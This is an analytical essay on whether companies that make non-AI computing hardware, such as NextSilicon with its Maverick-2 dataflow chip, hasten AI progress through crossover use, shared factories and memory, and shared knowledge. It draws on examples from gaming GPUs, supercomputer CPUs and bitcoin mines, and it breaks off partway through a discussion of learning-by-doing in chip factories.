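# How makers of non-AI computing hardware affect AI timelines

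## The question and the case that raised it

Most of the world's processors do work other than running artificial intelligence (AI). They draw graphics, run phones and office software, or simulate weather and aircraft wings on supercomputers, which join thousands of processors to work on one calculation. AI also needs a great deal of computing hardware, and the makers of AI chips rely on many of the same factories, components and engineers as the rest of the industry. Companies that design chips for other uses, such as weather simulation, could therefore bring advanced AI closer or delay it without intending to.

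An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Work that moves the expected date earlier "shortens" the timeline. Some people would welcome that, but most of those who have worried about hardware companies would not, because they fear that AGI could escape human control and want more time for *alignment* research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

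### The 2022 thread

In 2022 Yonatan Cale started a thread called *Will working here advance AGI?* on LessWrong, a discussion site where many users think AI could cause human extinction. He often talked to software developers who did not want to hasten a catastrophe by accident, but neither he nor they could tell which employers' work might do so. He thought a few short replies could probably change someone's career decisions. He invited questions about individual companies and offered people a way to answer anonymously.

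One of the companies was NextSilicon, where some of Cale's friends were considering jobs. His description of it ran to one line: it made chips for supercomputers and had not optimised them for neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most modern AI. The company's website added nothing to this, because NextSilicon was in *stealth mode*, meaning that it operated without disclosing its product. (It has since unveiled a chip called Maverick-2.)

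A commenter whom Cale asked directly looked at the website and found the stealth notice. The commenter guessed that 40 people joining NextSilicon would be less risky than one person going into AI capabilities research, the work of making AI able to do more. The commenter added that it would be safer still if nobody did either.

Taken literally, the guess puts the harm from one NextSilicon employee above zero and below a fortieth of the harm from one capabilities researcher. If the researcher brought AGI forward by a day, the employee would bring it forward by less than 36 minutes. The guess is only a ratio, so it doesn't give the size of either harm. The person who made it was reporting an intuition and knew only Cale's one line about the chip. Checking the guess requires an estimate of the harm from each kind of work.

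A user who posts as lc ranked employers from most to least harmful:

1. The capabilities side of a lab that aims at AGI, such as Google Brain, DeepMind or OpenAI. lc exempted the teams in those labs that do genuine alignment research.
2. Pioneering machine-learning research at a general technology company such as Facebook, which lc called "burning the capabilities commons" (the knowledge, tools and skills that any AI developer can draw on).
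3. Widely useful machine-learning tools. lc put software frameworks such as PyTorch here, along with the data company Scale and computer hardware specifically for machine learning.
4. "Somewhere deep below", making money for the parent companies of the big labs or investing in them. Certain general kinds of computer engineering might belong here too, depending on the specifics.

lc distinguished chips for machine learning from other chips, and NextSilicon ranks lowest on lc's scale, if it belongs there at all. lc thought that people lower on the scale who gave a reasonable share of their income to charity or alignment work were probably doing more good than harm. Another reply said that for work as indirect as compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, giving away even 1% of one's income would probably be enough to outweigh the harm. Both replies imply that the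 harm is small enough for a modest donation to offset.

The ranking sorts jobs by what the employer intends the product to do. This is a weakness, at least for chips, because the buyer of a general-purpose chip decides what runs on it.

One commenter in *Will working here advance AGI?* was less relaxed about work on the technologies underlying AI, and advised people to avoid anything AI needs, including hardware, operating systems, compilers, version-control tools and even development methodologies. The commenter compared the choice to joining Napoleon's army, arguing that a young Frenchman of 1807 without a noble father had few other ways to rise, whereas a programmer today has plenty of employers to choose from and gives up little by refusing. But the commenter made a large exception for people who had already spent years getting good at compilers and would earn most by continuing, and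 said they should continue.

Logan Zoellner gave nearly the opposite advice, to work wherever one would learn the most about machine learning. Zoellner argued that nobody can tell in advance whether compilers, hardware, formal mathematics or AI art will take AI past the danger point, so one person who abstains achieves very little and has to give up almost any career near technology. Zoellner added that the companies will hire someone anyway, and that it is better if that person cares about alignment. A critic replied that doing useful work at such a company is a fairly sure way to bring about dangerous AGI sooner, and that people can learn the same skills elsewhere.

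The cautious commenter and Zoellner disagree mainly about the price of abstaining, and I suspect each is right about a different request.

 Turning down one chip company costs a chip designer little. Turning down everything on the cautious commenter's list would mean leaving the computer industry.

Zoellner's point about hiring is also relevant to what Cale's friends needed to know. Another participant asked people to say which alternative they were comparing against, and noted that founding OpenAI in 2015 had different consequences from taking a job there in 2022. Likewise, joining NextSilicon has different consequences from founding it. The *counterfactual effect* of joining is the difference between what happens if a person takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. If the company would have hired someone about as good instead, this effect is much smaller than the company's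 total effect divided by its headcount.

Nobody in the thread offered a calculation, and the format favoured accusations. One participant warned that calling an employer harmful is easy, while defending one takes effort and invites a fight. As a result, readers could falsely agree that various companies are bad, and people at those companies could decide that talking to people on LessWrong is not worthwhile. After downvotes had hidden Zoellner's comment, the site enabled separate votes for agreement and for the value of a contribution.

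### "Rather indirect"

Cale also raised the worry in a separate, shorter exchange and got a calmer answer. Cale was told that the company might contribute to AGI, but only in a "rather indirect way". For example, AI would benefit if the company paid to improve a manufacturing process for its own chips and the process also turned out to help with matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's calculation.

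But a standard strict enough to condemn that would also condemn the entire supply chain for computers, the landlord who rents offices to DeepMind, and the city workers who keep its lights on and its water running. On this view, Cale's friends should not worry much unless they are contributing very directly to something with a clear path to improving AI.

The landlord example is a good reason not to count every contribution, however small, but it doesn't settle the case of the chip company. A landlord's building is easy to replace and doesn't affect how fast a computer runs, while a new chip design or manufacturing method might be hard to replace and might spread. Two contributions can both be indirect and still differ a thousandfold in size.

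Cale questioned a different assumption, that AGI will have no important component that needs heavy computing and is not a neural network. If it had one, a chip that is poor at neural networks could still matter. The reply he got cited the prediction site Metaculus, where users then put the chance that the first AGI would be based on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, at 85%. On that forecast, neural-network hardware is the most likely driver of progress. But this only partly answers Cale, because an AGI based on deep learning could still rely on a simulator or a search program that runs on other hardware.

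*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark alignment research, but objects that far more effort goes into making AI more powerful, and that a lab will use its safety findings for that purpose wherever they help. An engineer considering a job at an AI lab therefore has to weigh a possible benefit against a probable harm. Work at a simulation-chip company involves little of either, so the decision depends on how large its side effect on AI timelines is.

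### Direct effects, indirect effects and spillovers

A *direct effect* is a change in AI progress caused by work that produces AI or hardware designed for it. An *indirect effect* is a change caused by work aimed at something else.

For example, a baker who starts work in a village bakery adds to the supply of bread directly. If a quarry company builds a road to the village to carry its stone, and flour lorries use the road too, deliveries cost less and bread gets cheaper. This indirect effect is also a *spillover*, a benefit of one firm's work that others receive without paying its full value, since the bakery pays nothing for the road.

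The quarry could just as easily make bread more expensive by hiring away the baker's assistant. And if flour has always come by river, the road doesn't affect the price of bread.

The words "direct" and "indirect" describe what the work is for, not how much effect it has. An engineer at an AI-chip start-up that fails before it sells anything does direct work with almost no effect. Indirect work might have a larger effect, just as the quarry's road might affect the price of bread more than one extra baker does.

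### What there is to measure

Comparing a chip designer with an AI researcher requires a common unit. *Compute* is the amount of calculation available or used, counted in arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. *Price-performance* is the calculation that a dollar of hardware buys. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so that a method which needs half as many operations for the same result counts as a doubling. Put together:

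effective compute = spending on hardware × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

In an example with invented numbers, a developer spends $100 million on hardware that delivers 10^18 operations per dollar over its life, for a total of 10^26 operations. Researchers then find a training method that is twice as efficient, which raises effective compute to the equivalent of 2 × 10^26 operations under the old method. If chip designers had doubled price-performance instead, the result would have been the same. A 1% gain in spending, price-performance or training efficiency adds 1% to effective compute, which makes it possible to compare the contributions of people who do very different jobs.

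The formula's price-performance term covers only the chips AI developers buy, measured on the kind of arithmetic they run. A chip that doubles the speed of weather simulation doesn't change the formula's result if no AI developer can use it. The factors also affect one another. When chips get cheaper, developers may buy more of them or keep the savings.

### Three routes from a simulation chip to AI

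The most obvious way the company could affect AI timelines is that people may run AI on its chips, whatever the designers intended. If the chips run AI more cheaply than the ones a developer would otherwise have bought, effective compute goes up. But a developer could also spend money and programmers' time on chips that turn out to suit AI badly, and make slower progress as a result. This route has no effect if the chips never run AI.

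Makers of non-AI hardware can also affect AI timelines through shared suppliers. Chips for simulation and chips for AI may come from the same factories and use the same kinds of memory. When factory capacity or memory is scarce, an order from a supercomputer company can leave less for AI, which slows AI down. Over time, the same order may help pay for another factory or a better manufacturing process that AI chip makers also benefit from, as in the reply about matrix multiplication. If the manufacturer has spare capacity and learns nothing new from the order, AI chip makers are unaffected.

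The third is shared knowledge. Engineers publish designs, write software that others reuse, and change employers, and any of these can add to the capabilities commons. But an engineer who works on a simulation chip for five years is not working on an AI chip during that time. A company may also add nothing to the commons while it keeps its methods secret and retains its staff.

One company can affect AI timelines in several ways at once. NextSilicon could take factory capacity from an AI chip maker and, in the same year, train engineers whom that chip maker later hires. Whether AI then arrives sooner or later depends on which effect is larger.

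## How hardware built for other work comes to run AI

Whether developers will run AI on a chip built for other work depends largely on how closely that work resembles running a neural network. Rendering video game graphics turned out to resemble it closely, while simulating the air around a wing shares only some of its requirements.

### What suits a chip to neural networks

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a large table of *weights* (the values that training adjusts), and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer. Multiplying by the table is matrix multiplication, so a chip that does this quickly gets through most of a network quickly. The tables are usually *dense*, meaning that few entries are zero, and a chip can work through them in a fixed, predictable order.

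The numbers can also be imprecise, because a network adds up thousands of small contributions and their rounding errors tend to cancel. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025), a catalogue of AI processors, found that most of them run trained networks fastest on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Even 4-bit numbers are now common, according to xpu.pub's *NextSilicon Maverick-2 Accelerates High-Performance Computing*.

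*High-performance computing* (HPC), which is large-scale scientific and engineering calculation, normally uses *FP64*, arithmetic on 64-bit numbers with about 16 significant digits. A weather simulation, for example, takes thousands of small steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so rounding errors can grow. Dozens of 8-bit multipliers can fit in the area of one 64-bit multiplier, so a chip with a lot of FP64 hardware has less room for the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

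A chip's fast arithmetic is wasted if its memory can't supply numbers quickly enough. *Memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes a chip can move to or from its memory each second. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so the speed of the links between chips matters too, especially in training, where thousands of chips must combine their results at every step. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reports a 15-fold performance gain between two of its systems on one reasoning model. It attributes the gain to four-bit arithmetic, faster memory and links that carry 1,800 gigabytes per second.

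Better software can lower the cost of running AI as much as a new chip can. Nvidia reports that improvements to its software cut the cost of running one model from 11 cents to 2 cents per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in two months. A chip from a company new to AI starts without any of that tuning.

Many simulations differ from neural networks in the pattern of their data as well as in precision. A program that simulates a wing divides the air into cells, and each cell affects only its neighbours, so the matrix that describes these effects is *sparse*, or nearly all zeros. The program stores only the nonzero entries and their positions, and it spends most of its time fetching values from scattered locations in memory.

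### When memory sets the pace

A hypothetical AI chip does 1,000 trillion operations a second and reads 4 trillion bytes a second from memory. To run one layer with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns of weights, it must read 100 million weights. At two bytes each, that is 200 million bytes, which takes 50 microseconds to read.

For a single user, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per weight. Those 200 million operations take 0.2 microseconds, but the layer takes about 50 microseconds because the chip spends nearly all of that time waiting for memory. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic would therefore make no noticeable difference.

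If 1,000 users send requests at once, the chip reads each weight once and uses it 1,000 times. Reading still takes 50 microseconds, but the arithmetic takes 200, so faster memory would no longer help. The two times are equal at 250 users, because this chip can do 250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

Arithmetic limits some AI work, and memory limits the rest. Training processes large batches of data together, and a chatbot processes a long prompt all at once, so arithmetic usually limits both. The chatbot then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called *decode*. Each token requires another pass through the weights, so memory limits decode when few users share the chip. Memory also limits most sparse simulations, so a chip built for simulation could be good at decode but very poor at training or processing long prompts.

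### Inside Maverick-2

NextSilicon's Maverick-2 is an *accelerator*, a chip that takes over heavy calculation from a computer's main processor. It has a *dataflow architecture*, in which data moves through a network of calculating units. An ordinary processor fetches instructions one after another, and most of its circuitry manages that flow of instructions. NextSilicon co-founder Ilan Tayari estimates that only about 2% of a typical processor's area does arithmetic, according to The Next Platform's *NextSilicon Takes Aim At CPUs And GPUs With “Maverick-2” Dataflow Engine*.

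Suppose a program has to add two numbers and multiply the sum by a third, a million times. On a dataflow chip, software sets one unit to add and its neighbour to multiply. While the neighbour multiplies the first sum, the adding unit adds the next pair. The chip doesn't need to fetch an instruction for each step, and the sums never go back to memory.

Earlier dataflow machines mostly failed because programmers had to rewrite their programs for them. In NextSilicon's *Maverick-2*, chief executive Elad Raz presents the software as the real breakthrough. The company's compiler takes existing code, finds the parts that use most of the running time, and lays them out on the chip's grid. Small conventional cores on the chip, or the computer's main processor, run the rest. While the program runs, the software measures where the program spends its time and rearranges the grid accordingly. A reader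 of The Next Platform was reminded of Itanium, the Intel processor whose compilers were also supposed to find work that the chip could do in parallel but largely failed to.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Maverick-2 on its 5-nanometre process. According to ServeTheHome's *NextSilicon Maverick-2 Brings Dataflow and HBM3e to HPC Customers* (2025), the version with one die (a single piece of silicon) has 96 gigabytes of HBM3E and draws up to 400 watts. The two-die version has 192 gigabytes and draws up to 750 watts. AI chips also use HBM3E, a type of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside the processor.

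NextSilicon published its main test results in *Maverick-2 Powers HPC & AI At Half The Power* (2025), where it compared the chip with *graphics processing units* (GPUs), the kind of chip that now does most AI work:

- HPCG solves a large system of equations in which each unknown depends on a few neighbours, as in many physical simulations. Maverick-2 reached 600 billion operations a second at 750 watts, which the company says matches leading GPUs at half their power.
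- GUPS counts how many billions of randomly chosen memory locations a chip can update each second. Maverick-2 managed 32.6, nearly six times the GPU's figure.
- PageRank is Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links between them. Maverick-2 was ten times as fast as leading GPUs, and the company says it also handled graphs of more than 25 gigabytes that the GPUs could not process.

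The HPCG score shows that such work involves little arithmetic for each byte of data moved. In another test, the company measured the chip's memory speed at 5.2 trillion bytes a second. If HPCG used that full speed, the chip did about one operation for every nine bytes, far below the 250 operations per byte needed to keep the hypothetical AI chip's arithmetic units fully in use.

Addison Snell, an HPC analyst quoted in insideHPC's *NextSilicon Says Maverick-2 Chip Delivers up to 10x Boost*, admired NextSilicon for choosing tests that are hard for modern chips. But Raz says the results come from internal testing, and The Next Platform complained that the company did not name the chips it compared with its own. A reader there pointed out that GUPS and HPCG mainly test memory. If the rival GPU had cheaper graphics memory instead of HBM, the comparison would be a poor measure of the processors.

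The best outside evidence comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which installed 128 of the two-die modules in a test supercomputer called Spectra. NextSilicon's *Spectra Supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories Achieves Full System Acceptance* (2026) reports that the machine met Sandia's criteria on a molecular simulation, a simulation of thin gases and the HPCG benchmark. The announcement gives no scores, so it supports the claim that the chip runs real simulation programs but not the claims about speed. Los Alamos National Laboratory has also begun testing four of the chips, according to ServerNews' *LANL испытает ускорители Maverick-2* (2026).

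### Which AI tasks Maverick-2 could serve

Nobody seems to have published an independent AI benchmark of Maverick-2. NextSilicon names no AI program among Sandia's acceptance tests. In the company's August 2026 talk, *Breaking the CPU and GPU Boundaries in Simulation & Modelling*, Tayari reported success at "disaggregated small-batch decode", which means writing answers for a few users at a time while other machines process the prompts. The slides give no numbers for this.

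The earlier example's layer shows that the claim is still plausible. The Next Platform puts the FP64 peak of one Maverick-2 die at about a third of the peak of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. If that comparison uses the H100's figure for ordinary FP64 arithmetic, 33.5 trillion operations a second, the two-die module would reach about 22 trillion. At its measured memory speed, it could read the layer's weights in 38 microseconds. The arithmetic for one user would take only 9 microseconds, even at the FP64 rate, so Maverick-2 would finish before the invented AI chip, which needed 50 microseconds.

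With 1,000 users, the arithmetic would take about 9,000 microseconds, compared with 200 on the AI chip. Maverick-2 is probably faster at lower precision, which would narrow this gap but is unlikely to close it.

*Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports that users pay extra for the quicker answers that fast decode provides, and that AI labs such as OpenAI are evaluating special systems for it. Several of the chips already sold for this purpose have dataflow designs, like NextSilicon's, so NextSilicon would be competing with companies that built theirs for AI from the start.

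Microsoft's Maia 200, a chip for running trained models, is a useful comparison because its memory is so similar. The Maia figures below come from Lockwood's *Maia 200*.

| | Maverick-2, two dies | Maia 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 5 nm | TSMC 3 nm |
| High-bandwidth memory | 192 GB | 216 GB |
| Memory speed | 5.2 TB/s (measured by NextSilicon) | 7 TB/s (specification) |
| Built-in network links | 25 GB/s each way | 1,400 GB/s each way |
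| Main arithmetic | FP64 | 4- to 8-bit matrix multiplication |

Maverick-2 and Maia differ far more in their links than in their memory. If many chips are training a model with 10 billion weights, and each must send a two-byte correction for every weight after each step, each chip sends 20 gigabytes per step. That takes 0.8 seconds over Maverick-2's built-in links and 14 milliseconds over Maia's. Engineers can hide some of the delay or send data through the host computer, but they wouldn't choose links this slow for a machine designed to train large models.

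Software is another obstacle. Raz writes that Maverick-2 runs unmodified AI code, including programs written for Nvidia's chips. But *NextSilicon*, a user guide from NHR@KIT, a German university computing centre that has one of the accelerators, lists support for Nvidia's programming system and for AI frameworks as planned. The guide is undated and may repeat an older NextSilicon product page that listed the same plans. It's hard to know how much work a developer would face until outsiders run standard AI models on the chip.

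Maverick-2 could probably generate text with models small enough to fit in its memory, search large networks of linked data, and run research programs that mix simulation with neural networks. It seems poorly suited to training a frontier model. ServeTheHome's editor did not expect it to outsell Nvidia's chips in the AI market in 2026.

Other simulation hardware is more balanced between high and low precision. The main processor of the LineShine supercomputer does 60.3 trillion FP64 operations a second and also has matrix units for low-precision arithmetic (Dongarra, 2026). A laboratory that buys such a machine for physics can also use it for AI.

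### How graphics cards became AI chips

The best-known case of crossover began with video games. To draw a scene, a computer applies the same short calculation to millions of points and pixels, dozens of times a second. The pixels hardly depend on one another, so chipmakers built GPUs with many simple arithmetic units working in parallel, and gamers bought millions of them.

Neural networks, like graphics, consist of many simple calculations that can run side by side, but at first researchers could only use a GPU for them by rewriting the calculations as graphics operations. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung did this in 2004 and made a small network run about 20 times as fast, but few people followed them because the work was so tedious.

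Nvidia removed most of this difficulty with CUDA, a programming system it announced in 2006 and released in 2007. CUDA let programmers write general calculations for a GPU in a version of the common programming language C. Nvidia intended it for scientific computing, and neural networks were then an unfashionable area of AI research.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng trained large neural networks on a graphics processor (GPU) up to 70 times as fast as on a dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks. They kept the weights in the graphics card's memory, because moving them to and from the main computer would have used up the time saved, and they arranged the work so that thousands of small tasks ran at the same time.

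Nvidia was slow to see the opportunity in AI. In Stephen Witt's 2023 *New Yorker* profile of the company, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recalls telling about a thousand researchers in 2009 to buy Nvidia's cards. He then asked the company for a free one, and it refused.

Three years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in ImageNet, a competition to identify the objects in photographs, and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The network had 60 million weights and was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one gaming card, so they split it across two and trained it for five to six days. The correct label was missing from its best five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Much of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

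The cards cost about $500 each at launch. Developing a chip for deep learning would have cost tens of millions, and hardly anyone would have paid that for a method with so few believers. Gamers had already paid for the cards' design, so the games industry almost certainly made deep learning take off sooner. It is much harder to say how many years sooner, since ordinary processors were also improving and somebody might eventually have built the specialized chip.

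After 2012, engineers began designing chips for AI rather than for gaming. Nvidia released a software library for neural networks in 2014, and Google began using its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, in 2015. In 2017 Nvidia launched the V100, which had *tensor cores*, units that only multiply small matrices. The V100 could do 125 trillion low-precision operations a second but fewer than 8 trillion in 64-bit precision (FP64).

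GPU makers have shifted so far toward AI that they have reopened the simulation market to competitors. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, performs just over a trillion of the FP64 operations used in simulation each second, compared with 33.5 trillion for the H100. NextSilicon has an opportunity, according to xpu.pub, because GPU makers gave the space on their chips to AI.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea in computer science can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had both the standard method of training them and the type of network that later won at ImageNet. But processors then ran operations one at a time, which suited rival approaches based on logical rules. It took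 about two decades for neural networks to get suitable hardware, in the form of graphics chips designed for other uses.

Hooker worries that the winning ideas are now being locked in. As chip makers specialise in matrix multiplication, anyone with a different idea has to test it on hardware that runs it badly, so it will look worse than it is. She cites capsule networks, a proposed alternative method for recognising images, whose operations ran poorly on both GPUs and Google's chips. Her remedies include reconfigurable hardware and software that makes it easier to try an idea on several kinds of chip.

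One reply is that matrix multiplication became dominant for physical reasons rather than by luck. Mark Horowitz calculated in *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014) that fetching a number from main memory takes several hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. Any chip made with similar technology will therefore be more efficient at methods that fetch a number once and use it many times, as dense matrix multiplication does. Physics thus helped determine which methods would suit the hardware, though gaming may have determined when neural networks got it.

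Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that the AI methods that succeed in the long run are those that make the best use of growing computing power. On that view, running well on available chips is part of what makes a method good. This seems right about which methods succeed, but it doesn't answer Hooker's complaint that better methods might have succeeded if chips had developed differently.

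Researchers can also change an idea to fit the hardware. Albert Gu and Tri Dao developed Mamba, an alternative to the design behind most language models, and wrote its method of calculation specially for GPUs. In 2024 they recast its core as matrix multiplication so that tensor cores could run it, which made that part two to eight times as fast. Their success is some evidence that unconventional designs can survive, though they achieved it by making theirs more conventional, as Hooker might have predicted.

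If Hooker is even partly right, a maker of non-AI hardware could speed up existing AI and also make a neglected approach practical. Nobody would predict the second effect from the chip's scores on today's models. This possibility is the best argument for Cale's worry that AGI might have an important component that is not a neural network.

NextSilicon now makes a version of Hooker's argument to potential customers. In slides from August 2026, Tayari argues that chips specialised for particular models lead to stagnation, that newer models depend on a growing variety of algorithms, and that flexible hardware leaves its owners better prepared for "what's next in AGI". Because this is a sales talk, it is weak evidence about where AI is going, but better evidence that the company would welcome AI customers.

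### AI agents and ordinary processors

Sometimes AI changes in ways that let it use existing hardware. A *central processing unit* (CPU), the main processor of an ordinary computer, is far too slow to train a large network. But an *AI agent*, a model that carries out a task in many steps, spends part of its time using ordinary software, which runs on CPUs. A coding agent may write a change on a GPU, then compile the program, run the tests and search the files on a CPU. Developers also train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces, and CPUs run much of the software in them.

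Suppose an agent's task takes a minute, with 20 seconds of writing by the model on a GPU and 40 seconds of tests on a CPU. Doubling the GPU's speed would cut the total to 50 seconds, while doubling the CPU's speed would cut it to 40. A faster CPU usually helps the whole data centre less than this, because the GPU can serve other agents during the tests. It helps most when one agent has to finish a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

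Sweezy (2026) reports in *Qualcomm Lands Meta As Major Launch Partner* that Meta has signed up for Dragonfly, a line of data-centre chips from Qualcomm, which is best known for phone processors. The line includes a new CPU and an AI accelerator.

Nvidia's Vera CPU is the clearest recent case of simulation work feeding into AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory helped develop it over several years. In *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026), the laboratory's chief architect, Galen Shipman, says the work focused on needs that other chips had largely left unmet, especially memory bandwidth per core and irregular programs. Those needs came from simulation, and the laboratory now expects the same processors to run AI agents as well.

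Nvidia reports that in tests at Los Alamos, its Vera CPU was seven times as fast as the CPUs in an older supercomputer, Crossroads, on the laboratory's AI-agent software, and more than three times as fast on a heat-transfer simulation. One of the new machines, Mission, will have 2,300 Vera CPUs in addition to those attached to GPUs. The comparison favors Vera because Crossroads is due for replacement. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the laboratory's advice, since Nvidia would have built a faster CPU anyway.

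Vera also builds on technology used in phones, since it runs programs written for Arm, a family of processor designs that spread through mobile phones and car electronics. Sandia National Laboratories' *Not the largest supercomputer, but maybe the most interesting* recounts how the lab built the first large Arm supercomputer, Astra, in 2018, when the compilers and other software were still untested for such work. Los Alamos followed in 2024 with a partly Arm-based machine that used Nvidia's previous CPU. The laboratories wanted better simulations, but software they helped to mature is also useful on an AI company's Arm servers. Their contribution was probably modest, since Amazon was introducing Arm servers in its cloud at about the same time.

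NextSilicon is following the same path with Arbel, which uses RISC-V, an open processor design that is free to license. Arbel began as the control processor inside Maverick-2. In June 2026 the company announced versions with 64 and 128 cores for early 2028, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *NextSilicon Expands RISC-V Strategy with Enterprise AI and HPC Processor Roadmap* (2026). Raz said the company made the decision because AI agents call more and more tools and so need faster CPUs.

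NextSilicon's existing Arbel test chip runs at 2.5 gigahertz (billions of cycles a second), and the company is aiming for 3.4. According to Voltgrid News' *NextSilicon Arbel RISC-V Test Chip Hits 2.5 GHz* (2026), Arbel scores 2.6 per gigahertz on a standard test of general computing in NextSilicon's simulations, compared with 2.3 for an unnamed current rival. Even if both figures are right, a rival core running at about 3.85 gigahertz would match an Arbel core at its target speed, and today's rivals will have successors by 2028.

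Arbel changes the answer to the question Cale asked in 2022 because it is meant for both simulation and AI agents. That makes it partly AI hardware, so some of its effect on AI timelines is direct. The effect may still be tiny. Nobody has named a buyer for Arbel, and the public evidence of demand for agent-oriented CPUs is mostly product launches and early orders.

### Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin mining sites can be reused for AI even though their mining chips can't. Miners compete to find a number that gives a result below a certain value when put through a fixed scrambling formula called SHA-256. Specialised mining chips compute this formula trillions of times a second and can do almost nothing else. They can't multiply matrices of weights, as AI requires, and software can't add that ability, so they add nothing to the world's capacity for AI.

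A large bitcoin mine's warehouse can be reused for AI. The mine already has a power connection that might take years to obtain today, along with land, transformers and staff who can keep thousands of machines running. In June 2024 Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that had left bankruptcy protection that January, announced 12-year contracts to host about 200 megawatts of equipment for CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs for AI. Core Scientific expected the contracts to bring in more than $3.5 billion in revenue. In November 2025 another miner, IREN, announced a $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing, using Nvidia GPUs at its site in Texas.

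Converting a cryptocurrency mine to run AI requires rebuilding much of the interior as well as replacing the machines. Mining chips can sit in simple sheds with fans and can shut down whenever electricity is expensive, while AI servers typically need liquid cooling, fast networks and steady power. The main benefit of conversion is avoiding the wait for electricity, which is valuable when AI developers have money for chips but nowhere to power them.

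CoreWeave also started as a cryptocurrency miner, but it mined Ethereum, which was profitable to mine on GPUs. It could therefore switch its early hardware to other work, while Core Scientific, which was in nearly the same business, had to replace its machines because they used a different type of chip.

### When crossover happens

To run AI on hardware built for other work, outsiders must be able to reprogram it at a reasonable cost. Bitcoin chips can't be reprogrammed for AI at all. GPUs could be in principle in 2004, but this became practical only after CUDA. Whether Maverick-2 can be depends on a compiler that few people other than its maker's customers have tried.

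The hardware must also be better value than whatever AI developers can already buy, which has become much harder. Raina and his colleagues were choosing between a graphics card and a dual-core processor, whereas someone considering Maverick-2 for AI today can buy or rent chips made for AI, with years of software development behind them. AI developers are most likely to adopt a new general-purpose chip where those specialized chips perform poorly or are sold out.

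It also matters how many chips there are and who can get them. Graphics cards were widely sold in shops, so a student with a promising idea could try it that week. Spectra has 128 Maverick-2 modules, all in a weapons laboratory. At that scale, even a chip that ran AI superbly would have little effect unless its success persuaded the maker to produce many more, or to redesign it for AI as Nvidia did.

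CPU makers had an easier route into AI, because AI agents started using the software that CPUs already ran. Engineers didn't have to foresee this, and a company that had promised in 2022 to stay out of AI could have ended up supplying hardware for it anyway.

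## Competition and sharing in chip factories and memory supply

Chips that aren't used for AI can still depend on the same factories and memory suppliers as AI chips. TSMC makes both NextSilicon's Maverick-2 and Nvidia's AI chips, and the few companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sell most of it to AI chip makers. An order from NextSilicon can therefore both slow AI progress and speed it up.

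The order may use up *wafers* that Nvidia wanted (the silicon discs on which a factory prints chips), but it may also help pay for equipment that Nvidia will share. Filling it gives TSMC's engineers practice, which makes AI chips from the same production lines slightly cheaper. The finished chips might go to a laboratory that would otherwise buy Nvidia's GPUs, which leaves those GPUs for somebody else.

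### Sharing the cost of a factory

A new chip factory costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024), and very few chip designers could keep one busy. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) report in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that roughly 90% of semiconductor companies own no factory. These companies send their designs to a *foundry*, which makes chips for other companies. The largest foundry is TSMC, which Taiwan's government set up in 1987. It can afford each new manufacturing process because it pools the orders of many customers.

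Phone buyers paid for much of the equipment that now makes AI chips. TSMC started volume production on its 5-nanometre process in 2020, mainly for Apple's phones and tablets. Nvidia's H100 came out two years later on a version of the same process. Apple likewise used the 3-nanometre process first, in its 2023 phones, and Microsoft's AI chip, the Maia 200, followed in 2026. AI developers could not have bought enough chips to fill a 5-nanometre factory in 2020, so demand for phones almost certainly made the process available to them sooner than AI demand alone would have.

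AI companies now have enough money to pay for new processes themselves, which makes other customers less important. TSMC doesn't publish AI's share of its most advanced capacity, but it said that AI accelerators brought in a little under 15% of its revenue in 2024. Processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 69% of wafer revenue that year, and AI accelerators are made almost entirely on them, so accelerators probably accounted for about a fifth of advanced production. TSMC expected its AI accelerator revenue to double in 2025, so the share must be higher now.

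### Practice makes chips cheaper

As many as 90% of the memory chips from a new production line can be faulty, but with experience this can fall below 10%, according to Irwin and Klenow (*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, 1994). Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work, so raising the share of working chips from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each one to about a ninth.

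Economists call this *learning by doing*. They usually describe it with a simple rule: each time a factory's total output to date doubles, its unit cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate. As a formula:

cost of the nth chip = cost of the first chip × n^(−b), where the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b)

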